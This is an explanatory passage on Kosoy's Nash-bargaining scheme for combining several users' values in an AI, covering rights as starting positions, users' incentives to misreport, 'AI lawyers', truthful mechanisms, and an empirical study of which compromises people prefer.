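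Suppose A's life is worth 10 if she plays the trumpet at home and 9 if she doesn't. B never hears it, but B's life is worth 6 if she plays and 10 if she doesn't. Ordinary Nash bargaining, with death as the disagreement point, would stop her playing, because 9 × 10 is more than 10 × 6. Under Kosoy's scheme, the AI disregards B's objection in the first stage, so A plays. The second stage then starts from 10 for A and 6 for B, and A won't accept less than 10. But if B has a habit that A dislikes just as much and B values just as little, the second stage starts from 6 each and ends with both giving up their habits, for 9 each. The scheme treats rights as starting positions that people can trade away, so the AI doesn't have to reject an outcome that everyone prefers, as it sometimes must when rights are fixed.

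Denosing leaves $y$ alone, so it doesn't neutralise a user who wants the unobserved part of the universe to be terrible for everybody else. For such users, Kosoy suggested a stronger version that also treats $y$ as ideal. A commenter pointed out that the AI can't do this to everyone, because then nobody's wishes would determine $y$. If it did this to anyone too willing to let the bargain fail, it might also do it to altruists who fear that the future will contain vast suffering. Kosoy was content to do this to negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, if they would really stick to that view, and she thought there were few of them.

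The same commenter raised a harder problem about simulated copies. Suppose $i$ wants to experience $j$'s suffering in such detail that $i$'s own experience contains a copy of $j$. Under denosing, $i$ can choose that experience in the first stage, and $j$ can stop it in the second stage only if $i$ agrees. If the AI instead counts the copy as a user, someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering might have to experience Hitler's fantasies coming true.

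Kosoy replied that a rigorous answer would need a version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of how agents should reason about the computations that the physical world runs. There, denosing could treat the running of another user's mind as outside $i$'s concern, so almost any experience would satisfy a wish to watch $j$ suffer. She acknowledged that the theory had an unsolved problem that might prevent this. The commenter suspected that $i$ could get around the restriction with an indirect description, such as "whoever this evidence shows to be $j$". The protection against copies has therefore not been established, but the trumpet example needs only that the AI can tell one person's experiences from another's.

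### Getting the truth without money

All these bargains assume that the AI knows people's utility functions. Kosoy pointed out that with several users, learning their values becomes a mechanism design problem, because they have reasons to misrepresent themselves.

Exaggerating every number by the same factor no longer works, but lying about how the options compare with the fallback does. In the holiday example, C can claim that Y is no better than staying at home. The Nash rule then gives X a probability of 16%, Y 34% and Z 50%, and C's true expected value rises from 3.7 to 4.8. Now suppose each traveller claims that the two holidays they like less are as much worse than home as their favourite is better. Going by these claims, each would accept only a lottery that gives their favourite a probability of at least one half. No lottery can do that for all three, so they stay at home.

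Kosoy's remedy was to give each user an "AI lawyer", which would learn the user's true wishes and then submit whatever report served the user best. Users would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled liars would have no advantage over other people. Economists use the same device, the revelation principle, to turn any game of strategic reports into one where people report honestly to a mediator. The device moves the lying from the user to the mediator, so the outcome is the one that skilled liars would have reached. Kosoy accepted that this wouldn't be the ideal bargain.

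A commenter argued that it could be much worse than that. A lawyer would gain by claiming that some outcomes its client would accept are worse than death, because the AI would then have to offer the client something better. If all the lawyers do this, there may be no agreement left, as with the three travellers. Each lawyer would weigh a better deal for its client against a slightly higher risk that everybody dies, and would give too little weight to the danger to everyone else, so the probability of failure would be above zero. If failure were milder than death, the lawyers would take more risks and fail to agree more often.

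Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a satisfactory answer and listed other possibilities. A less powerful AI might help upload people's minds, so that the main AI could learn their values by inspection, or help build perfect lie detectors, though these might not catch self-deception. The AI could learn from records of how people behaved before they had any reason to influence it, if those records contain enough information. It could also start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. The records seem the most practical option, because nobody can change past behaviour. But people who expect such an AI would have a reason to start acting differently now.

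Her last suggestion was that there might be some clever mechanism she hadn't thought of. She noted that most known mechanisms rely on money, which doesn't seem applicable here, and that many impossibility theorems apply without money. The AI could issue an artificial currency, but that works best when there are many small decisions, and this bargain happens once.

Allowing VCG-style payments wouldn't make the Nash rule truthful. Suppose A values two options, P and Q, at 4 and 1, B values them at 1 and 2, and disagreement is worth 0 to both. The AI picks P, because the product of the two users' values is 4 for P and 2 for Q. If A's values were 15 and 11, it would pick Q, by 22 to 15, even though A's preference for P over Q had grown from 3 to 4. This violates weak monotonicity, which every truthful rule must satisfy. Lotteries don't help, because the probability of P falls from 83% to zero.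 Side payments between users change the problem, because both bargaining rules then pick the option with the highest total value. But both rules also divide the gains exactly among the users, and no truthful rule can always pick the best option and keep all the money within the group.

Kosoy's later research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, takes a different approach to agreement without payments. One part considers agents that run identical code and don't know in advance which role in a game each will play. Their best shared policy maximises the sum of the roles' utilities, each weighted by the probability the agents initially give that role. Kosoy says these probabilities can be seen as a notion of fairness. This is close to Harsanyi's argument about a chooser who could turn out to be anyone, except that the roles needn't be equally likely. She also asks whether the result extends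 to agents with similar but not identical beliefs. The result doesn't address people who gain by lying to a shared AI.

### What people consider a good compromise

A commenter in the 2021 discussion thought private utopias would disappoint a utilitarian almost as much as human extinction, because both fall so far short of the highest possible total utility. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian. She wanted a solution that the vast majority of people would accept if they thought it through honestly.

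Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the sum or the Nash product. Participants chose the "best compromise" among three hypothetical proposals from a local health department, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or lengthened people's lives. In one scenario, a proposal saved the groups \$1, \$101 and \$101 per visit, and another saved each group \$51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), while the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

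Some participants saw a bar chart in which area represented the sum, some saw a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, and others saw both or neither. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants. The main results come from 216 answers per condition to scenarios where the rules conflict and 132 to scenarios where they match.

| Chart | Rules disagree: chose Nash option | Rules disagree: chose sum option | Rules agree: chose their option |
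|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Guessing would give 33% in every column. The Nash option did best with the area chart, even though that chart was designed to illustrate the sum, so the charts didn't create the preference. Without charts, people often missed the option that both rules favoured, which suggests that many had trouble with the numbers. Moore and colleagues also found that participants preferred the Nash option to the one best for the worst-off group. The Nash option also beat the one favoured by a sum with a penalty for inequality, except at penalties where the two rules never disagreed.

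People clearly preferred the Nash product to the sum, but the word "compromise" may have encouraged them to look for something every group could accept. The scenarios also set the disagreement point at zero savings. If failing to agree would cost each group \$1,000 per visit, the factors would be 1,001, 1,101 and 1,101 for the unequal proposal and 1,051 three times for the equal one, and the product would favour the unequal proposal. The study therefore supports the Nash rule only with the fallback it used. It also couldn't test how people judge compromises when no common unit exists, because the units were the same for all the groups.

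Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of rule matters. The rules disagreed in 17% of scenarios with random numbers, but in only about 1.5% of 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a data set about moral dilemmas, and 0.7% of 12,600 from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. The participants were all US adults who judged the proposals as outsiders, whereas Kosoy's bargain would need the support of people who stand to lose something by it.
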